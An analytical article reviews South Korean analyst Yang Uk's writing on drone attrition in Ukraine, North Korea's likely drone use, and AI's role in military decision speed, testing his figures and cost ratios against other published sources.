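# Yang Uk on what the drone and AI war in Ukraine means for South Korea

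## Yang Uk and his reading of the drone war in Ukraine

Yang Uk is a South Korean military analyst and research fellow at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. He argues that the war in Ukraine has turned drones into ammunition, which armies use up and replace in huge numbers, but that South Korea still buys them as if they were aircraft. He holds a doctorate in military strategy from Korea National Defense University and spent more than twenty years in the defence industry and private military companies. He founded and ran IntelEdge, one of the first such companies in the country. Since leaving IntelEdge, he has commented on wars and weapons for television and the press, directed a centre on weapons of mass destruction at the Korea Defense Security Forum, and advised the National Security Office, the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the armed services.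 He also teaches at the Korea Military Academy and Hannam University.

Yang first gave his account of Ukraine in a December 2024 newspaper column, then expanded it and added figures in an Asan issue brief of 27 May 2026. A shorter English version followed in July 2026.

A few terms recur in these texts. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its own camera, usually to carry explosives into a target. A loitering munition is an armed drone that flies or waits until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. The Korean press calls it a suicide drone, and Yang uses that term for both FPV quadcopters that reach a few kilometres and the Shahed-136, a 200-kilogram Iranian design that can cross most of Ukraine. Drone attrition is his name for a war in which both sides use up drones in large numbers and the rate of replacement decides the outcome.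 The detect–decide–strike cycle, or kill chain, is the process of finding a target, choosing a response and hitting the target.

### From hobbyists to mass production

In *우크라이나 전장의 드론과 북한, 그리고 피의 교훈* ("Drones on the Ukrainian battlefield, North Korea, and a lesson in blood"), a column for the daily JoongAng Ilbo, Yang (2024) describes how Ukraine, short of Western weapons early in the invasion, turned to hobbyists who flew remote-controlled aircraft. They formed a volunteer drone unit called Aerorozvidka ("aerial reconnaissance"), wrote their own software, made disposable drones out of cardboard, and loaded grenades and shells onto civilian models. Surveillance and attack drones flew together in hunter-killer teams, so that the attack drone could strike as soon as the surveillance drone found a target.

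The army then gave its smallest units, platoons and squads, drones that cost a few thousand dollars at most. An anti-tank platoon could now spot armoured vehicles from kilometres away and either guide other weapons onto them or fly a drone into them. Yang writes that even a squad now values its drone above its machine gun. This frontline experience produced the FPV drone, a racing drone with explosives attached. It cost about $500 and could destroy a tank worth more than 5 billion won (some $3.3 million at the exchange rate he uses). North Korean troops, newly in combat on Russia's side, were learning this from hard experience. Yang adds that drones cannot do everything.

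Yang (2026) omits the caveat in the longer text, *한국의 드론 안보* ("South Korea's drone security"), and dates the start of an all-out drone war to 2024. By his count, Ukraine obtained 800,000 drones in 2023, 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, and is aiming for about 8 million in 2026. Russia began launching Shahed drones in September 2022 and increased its launches from about 800 a month in 2024 to more than 4,000 a month in 2025.

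Yang writes that the number of drones in the air has created a no-man's land reaching 10 to 20 kilometres from the front. He means a belt where surveillance drones can find anything that moves and FPV drones can attack it at once. In the First World War, the phrase meant the open ground between trenches, or ground that artillery controlled. Both armies in Ukraine have created specialist units to fight in this belt.

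Yang concludes that the contest has shifted from the performance of each weapon to how fast an army uses up drones and its industry's capacity to make more. He sees the same shift in the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. By his minimum count, American and allied defences intercepted 3,000 Iranian drones and close to 1,000 missiles, and the United States deployed several hundred cheap copies of the Shahed.

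Yang overreaches when he writes that both sides now commit loitering munitions in bulk instead of expending troops and equipment, since drones are still destroying both. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Molloy attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment to tactical drones. In a companion article, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, Molloy calls it a myth that drones are a "silver bullet" and holds that armies still need tanks to break through and hold ground, a view closer to Yang's position in 2024 than to his position in 2026.

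### How well the numbers hold up

The account of very fast growth is broadly right, but the individual figures are less reliable, mostly because the series mixes counts of different things.

Yang cites an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, for Ukraine's totals. The transcript, CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), supports his figures of 800,000 for 2023 and 2 million for 2024, which the researcher Kateryna Bondar gives. Her figure for 2025, up to 5 million, is a forecast made in May of that year. Yang's 4 million matches a different source on his list, Bruegel's *Ukraine* (2025), a policy brief from a Brussels think tank. In the brief, 4 million is a production target for small FPV and other one-way attack drones.

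A later paper from Romania's Land Forces Academy, Bojor and Mandache's *The $500 Drone That Kills a $3M Tank* (2025), records a Ukrainian plan to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. In December the defence minister expected the year's deliveries to reach 3 million, two-thirds of that plan, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). Molloy puts production at 4.5 million a year by 2025 but average use at a little over 200,000 a month, or roughly 2.4 million a year. Yang's figure of 4 million may still be about right for drones of all kinds, but none of these sources confirms it.

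Yang's figure of 8 million drones for 2026 looks like a capacity figure that became a target. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the country's industrial capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, which is what the factories could make with full funding. The official plan in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026* was somewhat lower, and TechRadar later reported 10 million. Yang's figure falls within this range, but it doesn't show how many drones reach the front.

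Yang's figure for 2024 is more clearly wrong. He says Ukraine obtained 1.5 million FPV drones that year and cites Bruegel, but Bruegel's figure of over 1.5 million covers drones of all types. The defence minister described the 2025 figure of 3 million as nearly two and a half times the previous year's deliveries, which implies about 1.2 million FPV drones in 2024.

In a 2025 brief for CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan count about 200 Russian Shahed launches a week in September 2024 and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025, or roughly 870 and 4,300 a month. Yang's figures fit these counts, except that he applies an early-2025 peak to the whole year, and the average before September 2024 was only 130 a week. He also cites a day when Russia launched 600 suicide drones at Ukrainian cities as an example of Russian FPV use. FPV drones fly 5 to 15 kilometres on average, so these were almost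 certainly Shahed-type weapons, and the double meaning of the Korean word probably misled him.

Yang gives no total for Russian FPV drones, although one would have helped his case. In the Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026), Ukraine's top commander says Russia plans 7.3 million this year, almost as many as Ukraine's entire capacity. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026), the Ukrainian General Staff says this is 3 million more than in 2025, which would mean about 4 million Russian FPV drones that year. Both figures are Ukrainian estimates of Russian plans. If they are roughly correct, neither army has a lasting lead in numbers, and replacement matters as much as Yang thinks it does.

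Yang's description of a no-man's land is well supported. At the CSIS event Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military, described a "kill box" reaching 10 or 15 kilometres from the line of contact, and Ukraine's deputy defence minister speaks of a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says FPV drones have created such zones in certain sectors of the front, a qualification Yang leaves out.

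Yang correctly presents the claim that FPV drones cause about 60 percent of Russian losses as Ukraine's own assessment. Ukraine's security council doesn't explain whether "losses" means people, vehicles or both. Yang's footnote supports the claim with figures for tanks only, saying that FPV drones accounted for 65 percent of all tanks lost and half of the modern T-90Ms. The article he cites for the 65 percent, the Kyiv Independent's *NATO*, attributes it to one anonymous NATO official speaking in early 2024 about "recent months", when Ukraine was so short of shells that it had to use FPV drones against armour. The T-90M share matches a count that Bojor and Mandache take from Forbes, 16 of 33 destroyed tanks, many of which had already been immobilised or needed several hits. They also cite a lower estimate, that FPV drones caused 45 percent of irrecoverable Russian vehicle losses and artillery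 35 percent. Molloy's figures make 60 percent believable for tactical drones as a whole, but for FPV drones alone it remains a claim by the Ukrainian government, which has good reason to advertise them.

### The cost table

The economic side of Yang's argument rests on a short table of prices.

| Weapon | Price | Target | Price of target | Yang's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | $1,000 | Tank (T-72, T-90) | $5,000,000 | 5,000:1 |
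| FPV drone | $1,000 | Armoured vehicle (BMP) | $1,500,000 | 1,500:1 |
| Shahed-136 | $30,000 | Patriot PAC-3 interceptor missile | $4,000,000 | 133:1 |
| Lancet loitering munition | $35,000 | M777 howitzer | $3,000,000 | 86:1 |
| Terra A1 interceptor drone | $3,000 | Shahed-136 | $30,000 | 10:1 |

Yang cites Bojor and Mandache for this table, but their paper contains no such table and gives no prices for the Shahed, the PAC-3, the Lancet, the howitzer or the interceptor drone. It does put an FPV drone at $300 to $1,000, and Bruegel estimates about $500, so Yang at least does not understate the FPV drone's price.

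The bigger problem is that dividing the price of a tank by the price of a drone gives the exchange rate only if every drone kills a tank. If an army uses *n* drones for each kill, the ratio has to be divided by *n*. At ten drones per tank, a kill costs $10,000 and the ratio falls from 5,000:1 to 500:1. At the five or six drones per armoured vehicle that Bojor and Mandache quote as one estimate, it is between about 830:1 and 1,000:1.

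The estimate of ten drones per tank is consistent with statistics from the field. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, kept records during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in Donbas and reports them in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. He found that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and detonated. The success rate dropped to between 20 and 30 percent when he counted missions that the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or interference. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of sorties, and a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off. If a tank takes three hits, a 43 percent success rate means seven sorties, and with a quarter of the drones unable to take off, seven sorties require a little over nine drones.

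Even so, 500:1 is an excellent ratio, and Yang's point still holds easily for tanks. It is weaker for ordinary targets. Most of Jajcay's missions targeted something that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit, and only a single-digit percentage were precision strikes that no other weapon could have made. A sortie used about $500 of materiel, while a mortar shell cost less than $100. The rest of the system also adds to the cost, since another, more expensive drone has usually found and tracked a tank before an FPV drone hits it.

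One team's records from 2024 and 2025 cannot establish the hit rate for a whole front, and his unit had no fibre-optic drones, which jamming does not affect. But Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, quoted by the Kyiv Independent, also put FPV accuracy below 50 percent. These hit rates matter for Yang's claim that production now counts for more than performance. The number of hits an army gets is the number of drones it launches multiplied by the share that work, so raising that share from 40 to 80 percent would produce as many extra hits as doubling output. Performance therefore still matters a great deal, but as reliability per dollar rather than the range or sophistication that peacetime buyers tend to pay for.

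In the Shahed row, the PAC-3 is the missile a defender might fire at the drone, not a target the drone destroys. The 133:1 ratio therefore holds only when the defender fires one $4 million missile per drone. Ukraine mostly tries to avoid this by using jamming, mobile gun teams, light aircraft and interceptor drones. Jensen and Atalan find that Russia often loses more than 75 percent of its Shaheds and that Ukraine has kept a favourable cost exchange, though it has run down its expensive Western interceptors. At the peak, they record about 110 hits a week from 1,100 launches. At Yang's price per drone, Russia was spending around $300,000 for each Shahed that got through.

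His last row points the same way. A $3,000 interceptor that brings down a $30,000 Shahed gives the defender a ten-to-one cost advantage, although the Korean table lists the interceptor in the column for attackers. The English text, *South Korea's Drone Security*, omits the table and the interceptor, and in it Yang (2026) asserts that the economics of drone warfare "fundamentally favor the attacker". His own figures do not support that, because they favour whichever side has the cheaper weapon that works. At these prices, the defender spends less than the attacker unless it needs ten or more interceptors per Shahed, not counting the cost of the crews and sensors that guide them.

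## How he expects North Korea to use drones, and how strong the evidence is

Yang regards North Korea as one of the countries adapting fastest to drone attrition. Its conventional forces are weaker than South Korea's, and cheap loitering munitions could help offset that. In his May 2026 brief, he forecasts two simultaneous attacks. Short-range drones would paralyse the border, while long-range drones and rockets would use up South Korea's air-defence missiles before North Korea fired its scarcer missiles. He infers this from North Korea's part in Russia's war, from an exercise in March 2026 and from Iran's attacks on the Gulf states.

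### Learning from Russia's war

North Korea has sent more than 16,000 personnel to Russia since October 2024, according to South Korean intelligence figures in AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026), and they have gained experience of drone, electronic and combined-arms warfare. Yang thinks the main lesson for North Korea is that the number of loitering munitions matters more than their precision. An army can lose hundreds of these munitions a day and still control the battlefield if its factories can replace them fast enough.

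North Korea also sends workers to Russia. Yang writes that more than 10,000 are already helping to build drones there and that the number will probably reach 25,000, and he concludes that this gives North Korea a way to acquire production methods. But the headline of one of his two sources, from the Seoul daily Chosun Ilbo, has some 10,000 young women going to Russian drone factories and presents technology transfer only as a possibility. Workers learn from assembly work how to run an assembly line, which is useful for mass production, but not how to design engines or sensors.

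Yang places these workers in a supply network that he calls CRINK, after China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Iran supplies proven designs from the Shahed family, and Russia supplies combat data and doctrine. China provides electronic parts and automated machinery, and North Korea provides cheap labour and an indirect supply route. Russia has shown that it can keep producing its own drones this way under sanctions. Yang expects production lines, technology and doctrine to move to North Korea, which could then build drones for itself and for export. Apart from the workers, he offers no evidence that this has begun.

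North Korea's drone programme also predates its part in the war. In January 2021 the ruling party set the goal of a drone with a 500-kilometre radius. Kim Jong Un unveiled two loitering munitions in August 2024, two months before the first troops left for the war, and ordered mass production that November. Yang notes that their roles resemble those of Russia's Lancet and Iran's Shahed, but that they look more like two Israeli weapons, the Hero-400 and the Harop. The resemblance to Israeli weapons is somewhat at odds with a network in which the designs come from Iran.

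Yang thinks that if North Korea follows the lessons of Ukraine, it will probably make between hundreds of thousands and millions of loitering munitions a year. He gives no figure for current output. In a March 2026 policy brief, *Iran's Asymmetric Drone Warfare*, Orta puts North Korea's existing fleet at about 1,000 drones. The size of a fleet isn't directly comparable to a year's output of expendable weapons, but North Korean industry would clearly have to grow enormously to meet Yang's forecast.

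### The exercise of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the party newspaper Rodong Sinmun reported that Kim had watched infantry and tank units practise a joint attack. In Yang's account, loitering munitions struck first, anti-tank missiles followed, and tanks then broke through. He thinks drones have taken over the opening bombardment from artillery, and that tanks now come in at the end of a battle instead of the start. He sees the same change in the new Cheonma-20 tank, which has thicker armour on top, where drones strike, and no longer carries a launcher for anti-tank missiles. He calls the result a North Korean drone kill chain.

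The exercise is thin evidence for a new way of war, because Yang's only source for it is state media, and an army that rehearses an attack for its leader can choose the targets in advance. It is good evidence of the order of attack that North Korea wants to practise, or at least wants to be seen practising, but not of how many drones the army could launch or whether they could find an enemy that hides, moves and jams them.

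Commenting on a North Korean drone test in The Washington Times in August 2024, Yang said the country wanted to show that it could build airframes, but that "the problem for them is sensors and communications". It also lacked battlefield surveillance. His 2026 brief doesn't explain how North Korea has closed these gaps. Drones that used AI to find their own targets would help. Yang is sure that North Korea wants them, but writes that it is unclear whether the country has working autonomous strike systems.

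Without a surveillance network, some targets are much easier to find than others. Runways and headquarters don't move, and cheap camera drones can watch the first few kilometres beyond the border. A radar gives away its position when it transmits. In 2024 the office of the South Korean lawmaker Yoo Yong-won studied photographs of the August test and concluded that North Korea seemed to be developing a drone that homes in on air-defence radars, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Developing Attack Drone Targeting Cheongung Radar*. Reserves and mobile launchers well behind the front are much harder to find.

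### A no-man's land at the border

Yang expects North Korea to send thousands of FPV drones and short-range loitering munitions against the forward line early in a war. They would attack guard posts, anti-tank positions, artillery observers, armour assembly areas, headquarters and radars. Surviving troops would have to stay hidden, and the belt along the border could become a no-man's land like the one in Ukraine.

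The defence would then begin to fail because troops and supplies could barely move. Reinforcements could not reach the forward units, and medics would struggle to evacuate the wounded. Engineers could not lay obstacles or repair roads and bridges. Drones would attack fuel and ammunition trucks as soon as they moved, so units would avoid resupply and run short. North Korean artillery and anti-tank missiles would add to the damage, and tanks would then advance through the gap on a few narrow routes.

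The last step of Yang's forecast is the weakest. In Ukraine, drones threaten anything that moves on either side, and an attacker has to move more than a defender does. A North Korean tank column on a narrow route would be an excellent target for South Korean drones. The forecast therefore holds only if North Korea has large numbers of drones and South Korea has too few drones and defences to counter them. Yang does say the no-man's land would appear only if South Korea lacked proper counter-drone measures. But he then says the defence could collapse rapidly, whereas similar conditions in Ukraine have mostly slowed both armies down.

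Ju Hyung Kim, who heads a defence think tank affiliated with the South Korean parliament, makes a more limited argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He starts from Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia in which about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy "destroyed" two battalions' worth of armoured vehicles in a day. The armoured units had no effective countermeasures, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

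South Korea has 2,300 to 2,500 tanks, and Ju Hyung Kim estimates that several hundred could be operating within range of North Korean surveillance and weapons in the first 72 hours of a major crisis. North Korea could spoil a South Korean counter-attack without destroying them, if broken optics, damaged tracks and missing fuel trucks held up 20 to 30 percent of the forward tanks. The danger would grow if a war over Taiwan had drawn away American reconnaissance and precision weapons. The 20 to 30 percent figure is an assumption, though, and the article also concedes that North Korea lacks Ukraine's drone industry.

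Ju Hyung Kim thinks tanks remain useful in Korea because firepower and shock still matter in its narrow corridors. Those corridors also leave both North and South Korean tank columns little room to disperse.

### Draining the air defences

Yang expects North Korea to attack targets behind the front with mixed fires, sending cheap weapons first and scarcer, more accurate missiles afterwards. It would launch hundreds of long-range loitering munitions and large-calibre rockets in repeated waves until South Korea ran low on interceptors for its Patriot batteries and for the Cheongung-II, its own medium-range air-defence system. Ballistic and cruise missiles would then hit runways, fuel stores and ammunition stores at air bases such as Osan, Cheongju and Gunsan, along with headquarters in Seoul, Pyeongtaek and Gyeryongdae. Yang thinks the campaign could go on for weeks.

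South Korea has already failed to stop a far smaller number of drones. On 26 December 2022, five North Korean reconnaissance drones, each about two metres long, crossed the border. Orta recounts that one entered the no-fly zone near the president's office and that fighters and helicopters shot down none of them in five hours. The incident exposed a gap in detecting small, low-flying aircraft, but it provides little evidence about whether South Korea would run out of missiles.

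An invented example shows how depletion works. Suppose the defenders have 600 interceptors, fire two at each target and face 100 targets a day:

600 ÷ (2 × 100) = 3 days

At Yang's figure of $30,000 per Shahed, the 300 drones would cost the attacker $9 million. None of the other numbers is an actual figure for South Korea's stocks or North Korea's launch rate, and how long the missiles would last depends heavily on them. If guns and interceptor drones stopped 80 of the 100 daily targets, the missiles would last 15 days. If the attacker could launch only ten drones a day, the missiles would last 30 days even without guns and interceptor drones.

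Yang's evidence that such a campaign is possible comes from the Iran war. In his mid-March op-ed *Middle East Drone War Looms on Korean Peninsula*, Yang (2026) writes that Iran had by then launched more than 2,000 drones and over 1,000 ballistic missiles at Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. The 3,000 interceptions in his May brief cover a longer period, so the two figures don't conflict. His Asan colleague Jang Ji-hyang gives similar figures in a June 2026 column, with more than 2,800 attacks on the Emirates and over 340 on Qatar.

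Other analysts describe the pattern Yang calls mixed fires. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* finds that drones kept up pressure at relatively low cost while Iran saved its better missiles for selected targets. In RUSI's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026), the air-power analyst Christoph Bergs says Iran deliberately targeted radars, communications, aircraft and air-base infrastructure. Yang expects North Korea to choose much the same targets.

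However, Iran did not keep up its rate of fire. On 25 March, less than four weeks into the war, the American commander in the region said that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key E-3 AWACS Damaged in Iranian Attack on Saudi Air Base*. That is evidence against Yang's scenario of mass attacks lasting for weeks. Compared with Iran's, North Korea's launchers would be much closer both to their targets and to the forces hunting them.

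Two days after that statement, Iran hit Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia and wrecked an American E-3, a radar aircraft that directs air battles. In a June 2026 column, Yang writes that Iran destroyed the E-3 with drones. He uses the attack to show that a loitering munition worth a few thousand dollars can disable an aircraft worth hundreds of millions.

Most reports don't support this. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an attack with a missile and drones, and Michigan Public's *Iranian missile hits an airbase in Saudi Arabia, injuring U.S. troops* (2026) also mentions a missile. RBC-Ukraine's *Iran destroys high-value US reconnaissance aircraft*, citing Bloomberg, attributes the loss of the E-3 to a missile strike, while Army Recognition's *US suffers first-ever combat loss of E-3 Sentry early warning aircraft* attributes it to both missiles and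 drones. Ishara's *Iranian Missile Strike Shatters US Air Force Eyes in the Sky* (2026) credits a drone swarm, but its headline refers to a missile and its date is two days later than the other reports'.

The E-3 was therefore lost in a combined missile and drone attack, and a missile is the more likely cause. Even if a drone did hit it, Yang himself puts the price of a Shahed at $30,000, not a few thousand dollars. The loss is better evidence for the value of combining missiles and drones than for his claim about cheap drones.

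### The October 2026 exhibition

Five months after Yang's brief, on 29 October 2026, Kim attended a drone exhibition and weapons demonstration at Wonsan. South Korea's Unification Ministry called it North Korea's first exhibition devoted entirely to drones, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). AsiaOne describes racks of small loitering munitions and mock targets resembling South Korean K9 howitzers, M1-type tanks and radar vehicles, which are broadly the targets Yang expected.

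Analysts disagree about what the weapons can do. Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense Security Forum, where Yang once worked, told Financial News, a Seoul business daily, that a large stealth drone on display was a technology demonstrator, not a mock-up. He pointed to its serial number and low-visibility national markings, but a mock-up could carry both. Financial News also took images of an assembly plant for cardboard and quadcopter loitering munitions as proof of mass production. The images are better evidence that a production line exists than of how much it makes. The Seoul Shinmun, another daily, nevertheless accepted in an editorial that North Korea had reached mass production and warned that South Korea was behind.

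Park Soo-chan, a defence reporter at the Segye Ilbo, questions whether the technology is ready for combat. Oh (2026), in *北 '드론 30종'의 허와 실* ("The truth and hype of North Korea's 30 drone types"), is also sceptical and thinks South Korea would lead if it lifted restrictions on its large companies. Oh acknowledges that talk of North Korean superiority had spread, partly because South Korean drones kept crashing at a demonstration in Pocheon in September. The number of types is a poor measure because old models stood beside new ones, as Reddy (2026) notes in *Kim Jong Un calls for 'absolute superiority' in drones*. Independent journalists had no access to the event, and nobody outside North Korea could verify the official pictures.

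On 11 November the South Korean defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, told a parliamentary committee that South Korea still had the upper hand in conventional forces but that North Korea was closing the gap in science and technology (Park, 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*). Kang's remarks support Yang's view that North Korea is catching up, but not Yang's warning that it could gain drone superiority on the peninsula.

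Yang forecasts how North Korea would use drones in an all-out war. De Graaf (2026), in *Drones could expand North Korea's gray zone options*, doubts that drones will fundamentally change the military balance. De Graaf expects North Korea to use them for coercion short of war, which would also force South Korea to spend more on defence. De Graaf's forecast is safer on present evidence, because North Korea has already flown a drone over Seoul and back but has not shown that it can launch thousands of drones in a campaign and replace those it loses.

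## AI, speed of decision and electronic warfare in his account

Yang's argument about drones rests on his older idea that an army wins a modern war by wrecking its enemy's ability to make decisions. He calls this decision-centric warfare. In a footnote to the May 2026 brief, he defines it as finding, analysing and judging faster than the enemy and using the results to strike, until the enemy can no longer decide anything in time.

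### From a kill chain to a kill web

Yang set out the idea in a March 2023 Asan report. The report is about mosaic warfare, an American concept that he treats as one way of waging decision-centric war. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed the concept in August 2017. According to *A Proposal for Korean armed forces preparing toward Future war* (2020), the DARPA official Timothy Grayson compared existing weapons to puzzle pieces, each of which fits in only one place. He wanted sensors and weapons that commanders could swap and recombine like tiles.

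Yang says that American military dominance rested on kill chains, and that the United States turned to mosaic warfare as China and Russia eroded that advantage. If an army has enough sensors and weapons, any surviving sensor can pass a target to any surviving weapon. The kill chain, which depends on one sensor reporting to one headquarters that commands one weapon, then becomes a "kill web".

If a sensor, a headquarters and a weapon each have a 70 percent chance of surviving, a single chain that needs all three works 34 percent of the time (0.7³). In a web with three of each, a stage fails only when the enemy destroys all three of its tiles, which happens 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³), so the web works 92 percent of the time (0.973³). This assumes that losses are independent and that every tile can communicate with every other. If jamming shuts down their shared network half the time, the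 web works only 46 percent of the time, and adding tiles barely helps.

The 2020 paper also suggests that a mosaic force could accept a war of attrition, because it would recover quickly from losses and few of its people would die. Yang's later account of drone attrition is similar, but the systems lost are much cheaper.

His example from Ukraine is GIS Arta, a command-and-control network that he says let the Ukrainian army fight a mosaic war. An, Min and Eom (2023), who studied how South Korea could adopt mosaic warfare, also write that Ukraine has used it. They propose pairing an AI staff with a human commander. Yang says the decisions an army makes with a network matter more than having one.

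### Slowing the defender down

Yang claims that massed drones weaken a defender even when the defender shoots them down. They arrive low and from several directions, and the defender has to detect and identify each one and decide how to respond. For this reason he calls drones a "structural weapon", and he writes in the English summary that they can disrupt an adversary's "decision architecture".

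Drones could plausibly arrive faster than an air-defence crew can process them. If the crew needs 30 seconds to identify a target and assign a weapon to it, it can handle 120 targets an hour. If 150 arrive in an hour, the backlog grows by 30, even if every shot hits. Yang adds that AI would make this worse, because a drone that flies low and picks its own route and target leaves the crew less time for each step.

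Yang gives no measurements of how long commanders took to decide in Ukraine or the Gulf. Ukraine was still stopping most Shaheds after more than two years of raids, which suggests that the raids had not paralysed its defence. A defender can also reduce delays by dividing the work among many gun teams and interceptor crews, as long as they don't need permission from above for every shot.

At the end of the brief, Yang calls drones the "physical layer" of future war. The term comes from computer networking, where it means the hardware that carries the signals. AI and command systems would be the logic layer, which determines what the hardware does, although the brief doesn't use that name. This division helps explain why he wants both mass production and better command networks, but it is less useful for a drone that recognises its own target, because such a drone belongs to both layers.

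### Two columns on AI

In May, nine days before the brief, Yang published a column in the magazine Economy Chosun about the war in Iran, which he calls the first real case of AI changing the structure of war. He writes that AI drastically cut the time the United States needed to gather intelligence and to identify and rank targets, and that processing data where sensors collected it brought this close to real time. The column gives no figures for the time saved and cites no sources. Yang had also written in a March column that the United States used AI to select targets and manage the battle.

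Yang also argues that weapons have become software. A single update can make a drone better at finding targets or evading jamming, and the code changes within weeks or months, while South Korean procurement takes years. The data centres and communications networks that support this software also become targets. Wouters (2026) supports this part of his argument in a policy brief on the same war, attributing the effectiveness of drones to quantity, rapid innovation and adaptability rather than technological complexity alone.

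Yang then warns of a "paradox of speed". The more AI takes part in decisions, the less time people have to intervene, and the two sides' machines may start reacting to each other. The slowness of human judgement used to act as a safeguard, which is now disappearing. He writes that automated detection and response around the Strait of Hormuz repeatedly raised the risk of escalation, but he doesn't name an incident. He concludes that deterrence will depend on controlling the speed of AI as well as on the number and power of weapons.

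The last of his five recommendations is that South Korea should make AI control and "speed management" part of a new deterrence strategy, but he specifies very little about how to do this. He doesn't say which decisions should wait for a person, how long they should wait, or why North Korea would slow down too. His first recommendation is a faster, AI-based command system, because he expects the speed of decisions to settle wars. If he is right, a country that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, a problem he doesn't address. The warning doesn't appear in the May brief, where he wants to redesign homeland defence to minimise delays in decision-making.

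Yang was much less worried in October 2022. In *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야* ("AI drones and a manned-unmanned force must stop future threats"), another Economy Chosun column, Yang (2022) backed Defense Innovation 4.0, the new Yoon Suk-yeol government's plan for a high-technology military. The defence ministry's roadmap had three stages:

- **By 2023:** "initial" autonomy, with AI analysing images for surveillance and reconnaissance.
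- **By 2027:** semi-autonomy, with AI recognising and judging situations in systems such as uncrewed combat vehicles and boats.
- **From 2028:** full autonomy, with AI also making decisions.

Yang thought the plan was persuasive enough to outlast the government, partly because South Korea is running short of young men. Manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed units and uncrewed systems fight as one force, promised to make up for the shortage. He cautioned that the systems would need a reliable high-capacity network and that the government should set goals it could reach during its term. He didn't discuss mistakes by the machines or who would control them. A year later, Dong Yon Kim's *North Korea's Grey Huddle* (2023) criticized the same plan and pointed to failings in fully automated weapons.

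Yang's later concern is an improvement, although he doesn't explain what changed his mind. The army's present schedule is also more cautious than the roadmap, under which full autonomy was supposed to begin in 2028. The army began testing a mixed squad of soldiers and machines in July 2026 and plans to test a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028, according to Bahk (2026), in *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*.

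### What AI does in Ukraine

Yang tends not to distinguish between three uses of AI. In target recognition, software marks a likely vehicle or soldier in a drone's video. In terminal guidance, a pilot chooses the target and software keeps the drone on course for the last stretch, even if the radio link fails. In decision support, software combines information from many sources and recommends targets or weapons to a commander.

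None of these necessarily makes a weapon autonomous. In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) call a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. They also note reports that the parties to the war in Ukraine use AI decision support.

The best-documented gain is in accuracy. In an article for the US Army War College, Kirichenko (2025) puts the accuracy of FPV strikes at 30 to 50 percent without AI and around 80 percent with it. The lower range fits the hit rate that Jajcay, the former Slovak officer, recorded with his own team. At 80 percent, hitting a tank three times would take about four sorties, compared with seven at his rate. AI considerably changes the economics of drone attrition, but it doesn't help when a drone is too faulty to take off.

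A higher hit rate doesn't show that headquarters decide faster, though, and Kirichenko thinks human involvement in the final judgement is still crucial. In a footnote to the brief, Yang writes that surveillance drones use AI to find targets in no-man's land. This claim goes further than Kirichenko's evidence, which is consistent with software helping pilots hit targets that people have chosen.

His larger claim, that the centre of war has moved from weapons to the speed of decisions, is also an inference. Watson (2026) makes a similar argument in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, saying that AI unsettles the traditional view that destructive power lies in the weapon and people decide when to use it. But Watson's argument is about how to think about lethality, and it doesn't establish that the faster side has been winning in Ukraine. The front has moved slowly even though both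 armies use these tools.

### Jamming and the ways around it

Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or protecting radio links, satellite navigation and sensors. Yang's own texts cover it only briefly, which is a serious gap because his theory depends on keeping sensors and weapons connected. In the May brief he lists jammers and tactical electronic-warfare systems among other defences, and says that radio frequencies reserved for drones will be the hardest thing to secure. He doesn't mention fibre-optic control.

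Yang gives electronic attack a larger role in two columns. In April 2026, he wrote that North Korea had just shown off electromagnetic weapons and carbon-fibre bombs, which disable power grids. He expects it to use such weapons to paralyse South Korea's command system before drones and rockets drain the air defences. In the May column, he adds that an army could disable a combat system without firing a missile by deceiving its sensors, contaminating its data or distorting its algorithms. He had made a similar argument about people in a 2025 report on cognitive warfare, which examined how states manipulate judgement through social media.

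Jamming is one of the main reasons drones fail in Ukraine, as Jajcay's records showed. Transmitting can also give away a unit's position. Asia Business Daily's *Computation Outpaces Gunfire* quotes a description of electromagnetic fields as "the new terrain", where soldiers have to hide their signals and heat as well as themselves. A kill web with many sensors and weapons in constant radio contact would be hard to hide.

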